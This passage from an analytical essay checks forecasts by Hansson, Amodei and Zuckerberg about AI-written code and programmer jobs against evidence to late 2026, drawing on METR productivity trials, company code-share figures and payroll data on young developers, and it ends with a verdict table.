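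Young women who reached working age afterwards were just as likely to have a job as before, even though the machines may have closed off an entry-level job for as many as 10 to 15% of the most affected generations. Some went into lower-paid work such as food service, and others became typists and secretaries. This supports Hansson's view that new work appears. But typing is also third on his list of jobs that disappeared, so some of these women moved into another trade that machines later took over.

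That change was also slow. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *AI is going to kill all the jobs*, AT&T took from 1920 to 1940 to mechanize just over half of the American network, and there were still 350,000 operators in 1950. The move out of farming took two centuries, so most families could leave it when the children chose other work. Hansson expects programming to change faster. In Austin he predicted that handwritten code would last only until the end of the year, and he told Fridman that AI had made decades of progress in nine months. If he is right about the speed, his examples are less reassuring to somebody in the middle of a career. A Semafor columnist likewise expects the gap between losing the old jobs and finding the new ones to last longer than people think.

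The examples can't show whether the new work will be in software. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that AI will eliminate some jobs and also change what human expertise is worth, and that it is very hard to know which occupations will do well. Programmers' prospects depend heavily on whether deciding what to build remains a human skill, and by August Hansson no longer assumed that good ideas had to come from people.

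Hansson told Fridman that nobody should make light of people getting hurt, but that "we must suffer in the moment for future generations to live more prosperous". He didn't suggest any way for the people who gain from cheap software to compensate the programmers who lose their jobs.

### How far he now agrees with the forecasters

Hansson has accepted that AI will write most code and that it can match a mid-level engineer at much of the work. In August he said that agents already outclassed the median programmer's contributions to an average open-source project. He would rather receive a pull request from an agent than from a person, partly because he feels less bad about rejecting an agent's work.

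Hansson accepts that a given amount of software will need fewer programmers, and he would bet that their total number has peaked. But he allows that demand might grow enough to prove him wrong. Like Zuckerberg and Amodei in early 2025, he hasn't said how many jobs will disappear or when.

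## How the forecasts and the objections compare with the evidence to December 2026

### Amodei's deadlines

Amodei's forecast is the easiest to check because he gave percentages and dates. He predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code between June and September 2025, and perhaps essentially all of it by March 2026.

By late September 2025, Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask and had no AI tools to sell, was reporting a similar figure. He thought AI had written more than 90% of an infrastructure component at his new company. Willison (2025), in *Armin Ronacher*, pointed out that such claims had mostly come from people who sold AI tools, and took Ronacher's more seriously.

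Ronacher still needed his expertise. He asked for a rate limiter, which stops users from sending a server too many requests. The AI's version worked, but it stored its data badly and had no jitter, the small random delays that keep programs from all retrying at once. He called this "easy to fix if you know rate limiters, dangerous if you don't". Hansson's complaint about hidden bad assumptions therefore still held, even though AI could write nine-tenths of the code.

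About six months after his forecast, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the 90% was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research, an AI safety group outside Anthropic, estimated in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that only a minority of teams had reached 90% and that the company's average was more like 50%.

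Google was at about 50% that autumn. The forecast therefore failed for the industry as a whole and probably for Anthropic too. Hansson was right to doubt that AI would reach 90% even by the end of the year.

By January 2026 some engineers at the leading labs had stopped writing code. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code at Anthropic, said AI had written all of his code for more than two months and "pretty much 100%" of the company's. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon said he no longer wrote any code. But *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70 to 90%. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* gives the figure as 70 to 90% of code "with Claude Code assistance", a looser wording that could include code that a person and the AI wrote together.

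John Gruber, a technology writer, had marked 13 March 2026 in his calendar because he expected to laugh at Amodei's forecast that day. Instead, he wrote in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI might well be generating 90% or more of new lines of code. He had no measurement, but he noticed that people were using AI to make programs nobody would otherwise have written, which the forecast had left out. If programmers still write 100 lines a day and AI adds 1,000, AI's share is 91% without any drop in what programmers write.

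Google's figure was lower. In April 2026 Pichai wrote in a blog post that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. He described this code as "AI-generated & approved by engineers" (quoted in Kanchwala, 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*). The figure doesn't measure how much correction the code needed before approval. In May, 404 Media reported that Google employees were sharing memes about how bad the AI was at coding and how it made their jobs harder.

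According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's products, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. That was a large increase in a little over a year, but it was still short of "essentially all", and the second deadline had already passed.

### Outside the leading labs

Other companies reported much lower shares, though some of their figures are old. Satya Nadella said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of Microsoft's code, and Salesforce gave a similar number. The best independent measurement Nolan cites is a January 2026 study in *Science*. Its researchers estimated that AI had written about 29% of Python functions from the United States on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a smaller share of those from elsewhere. The study covered code written some time before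 it was published, so the share in January was probably higher. Moon (2026), in *METR Redesigns Its AI Productivity Study*, gives 26.9% of production code in February, but this is a short blog post and weaker evidence than the *Science* study.

In mid-2026, Claude Code made 4.5% of the public commits (saved sets of changes to a program) on GitHub, or 2.6 million a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is a minimum for AI's contribution, because it leaves out competing products and the private code that most companies keep. No known measurement covers all the code people and AI were producing in late 2026, so nobody can say with much confidence whether the industry has reached 90%.

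Zuckerberg's less specific prediction, that AI would "over time" write a lot of the code in Meta's apps, seems likely to prove right. Meta was aiming for AI to generate roughly the same share of its code as at Google by mid-2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026).

### Whether AI matched a mid-level engineer

Meta's targets for AI use are weak evidence about Zuckerberg's prediction on mid-level engineers. For 2026, Meta wanted 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than three-quarters of the code they committed. It could reach that goal even if the AI needed help at every step. Meta is not known to have reported that it met the mid-level standard in 2025.

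METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI can do, has tried twice to find out how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. For the first trial, from February to June 2025, it recruited 16 developers from major open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, mostly jobs of an hour or two. METR decided at random which tasks they could use AI for, because they might otherwise have used it only on the easy ones.

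Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026) reports that the developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. The confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer.

The developers in METR's study knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from AI than a newcomer would. METR was also measuring how much AI helped a person, while Zuckerberg was talking about an AI that could do the job itself. Still, an AI that could do a mid-level engineer's work in the spring of 2025 ought to have saved these developers some time. The result fits Hansson's view that checking AI's work could take as long as doing the work yourself. It is also a reason to be careful with his later estimates that agents make a good programmer five or ten times as productive, since METR's developers were experts and thought AI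 had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers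 up by early 2026, but the trial can't show how much.

METR has since tried a design that avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. In the pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. Everyone used AI, so the pilot doesn't show the total gain from using it. But it gives some support to Hansson's memory of 2026, in which progress stalled around Opus 4.6 and started again with Fable.

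In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI estimated how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without anybody stepping in. In October they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%, up from 13%. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

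The researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, so the models may have improved by less than the rise implies. But finishing without any help is a strict test. An agent that needs one correction during a four-hour job fails, even though it may have saved the researcher most of an afternoon. OpenAI's staff clearly valued the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's staff in exchange for three months with the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The question was hypothetical, and others at the company complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement.

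The Rundown AI also reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic says Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a broad request, under human supervision. Claude was already writing more than 80% of the company's production code by then. The two figures cover different kinds of work, and the 26% is based partly on Claude's own ratings, but the gap between them illustrates how much of the work remains when AI writes most of the code.

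Zuckerberg's forecast was probably slightly too early, though he had allowed for a delay into 2026. By January 2026, even Hansson was crediting agents with building substantial features. Judging by OpenAI's numbers, agents now seem to work at a mid-level engineer's standard on some kinds of task but not others. OpenAI's researchers probably have harder tasks than the average company does.

### More code, slower reviews

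Hansson's objection about checking has held up better than his complaints about the code. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared companies that had adopted AI coding tools with those that hadn't yet, using records of 300 million events at 718 companies, including code changes, assigned tasks and calendar entries. Both assistants and agents made programmers more productive at coding, but these gains were not fully reflected in how much software the companies produced or how many people they employed.

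With agents, the delay came from code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. According to The Next Web, human review also became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude's output grew.

This supports Hansson's doubt that a software business could lay off half its programmers and still go faster, though Chen and Stratton didn't study firms that had tried it. If agents can take over much of the reviewing elsewhere, as they have on Omarchy, the bottleneck will ease.

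### Jobs

The fullest evidence on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses the payroll records of American employers that use ADP, a payroll company. The paper follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect. Software developers are in the most exposed group.

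They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4% after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, compared with 6% for all workers in the sample. The difference was among workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. If it had grown as fast in the two most exposed groups as in the others, those groups would have had 110 young workers in June 2026 for every 100 in 2022. They had 89, which is 19% fewer.

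That number is not directly comparable with the 16% decline that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, because they adjusted the earlier figure for changes affecting each firm as a whole. By the simpler method they now use, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and grew by four points over the next eleven months.

Employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20% between October 2022 and July 2025, according to Sivan's summary of the original paper. The July 2026 update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* still shows a large decline for this age group, along with a modest decline for the next-youngest developers and growth in the number of older ones. This is roughly what Hansson described to Orosz. It fits less well with the Thoughtworks participants' worry about mid-level engineers, though age is only a rough guide to rank.

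The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people. They did not dismiss more of them, and departures fell. One reason to distrust layoff counts as a measure of AI's effect is that they leave out people who were never hired. Another is that employers choose the reasons they announce, and AI sounds better to investors than a hiring mistake. Job advertisements are also an imperfect measure. Nolan reported that openings for entry-level software engineers had declined, without claiming that AI was the cause, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that AI can also lead employers to post jobs they have little intention of filling.

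### Whether AI is the cause

Some economists blame the decline on the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and Hansson blames the layoffs on technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation by adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates, and the gap hardly changed. Their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how higher rates affected software companies.

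They also removed technology firms, and separately all computer occupations, and found much the same pattern among the remaining workers. This is good evidence that something broader than a technology slump is affecting young workers. It is less useful for explaining what happened to programmers, because it leaves them out. Young developers could be suffering at the same time from AI, from earlier over-hiring and from a 2022 change in American tax law that stopped companies from deducting software development costs immediately.

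The timing suggests a mixture of causes. Occupations exposed to AI boomed in the pandemic, then fell back to about their earlier position by November 2022. They kept falling for more than three years afterwards, which is hard to explain as a correction to the boom. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab says the declines before 2024 were probably not due to AI, and coding agents didn't reach most programmers until 2025.

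Two other results weaken the case. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 percentage points to 9. For 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the researchers' payroll records but only 2 in a national survey, too small to distinguish from zero. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that they can't yet answer definitively whether AI is causing the changes.

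Hansson's bet on "peak programmer" is also unsettled. With fewer young developers and more older ones, the total number of developers could rise or fall, and a fall over a few years wouldn't prove that it will never recover. Some evidence supports his later view that experience matters less than he had thought. Anthropic found that success with Claude Code depended on how well people understood the problem, whether or not they had trained as programmers, and that experts did only modestly better than people with intermediate knowledge.

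### Hansson's own deadline

Hansson forecast in Austin that handwritten code would stop making economic sense almost everywhere by the end of 2026, which is still a few weeks away. Even then, the forecast will be hard to judge, because companies can keep writing code by hand for years after it stops making economic sense. An agent's failure at a task also doesn't make handwritten code worthwhile if a programmer can correct the agent and have it try again.

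Google's 75% figure and the developers who wouldn't work without AI even when METR paid them are signs that Hansson is right about the direction. But his claim of "virtually all" goes well beyond the evidence, which comes mostly from AI labs, large technology companies and open-source programmers.

| Claim or objection | Date | What happened | How firm the verdict is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg: AI will probably work as a mid-level engineer in 2025 | January 2025 | Agents could do substantial supervised work by the end of the year, but unevenly | Moderate: somewhat early |
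| Amodei: AI will write 90% of code by September 2025 | March 2025 | About 50% at Google, and probably at Anthropic | Firm: wrong for the industry |
| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code by March 2026 | March 2025 | True of some engineers; 75% at Google in April | Firm: too early, though he hedged |
| Hansson: checking AI's code takes as long as writing it | December 2024 | AI slowed experts down in early 2025; reviews were still a bottleneck in 2026 | Moderate: right at first, weaker now |
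| Hansson: AI won't write 90% of code by the end of 2025 | July 2025 | It didn't | Firm: right |
| Hansson: a firm can't halve its programmers and go faster | December 2025 | Faster coding only partly became more software | Moderate: supported, but not tested directly |
| Hansson: juniors' position has become more tenuous | April 2026 | Far fewer developers aged 22 to 25 than in 2022 | Firm on the decline, weak on AI as the cause |
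| Hansson: the number of programmers has peaked | April 2026 | Fewer young developers, more older ones | Open |
| Hansson: handwritten code will make no economic sense almost anywhere by the end of 2026 | September 2026 | Strong movement at leading firms, little evidence elsewhere | Open, and probably too broad |
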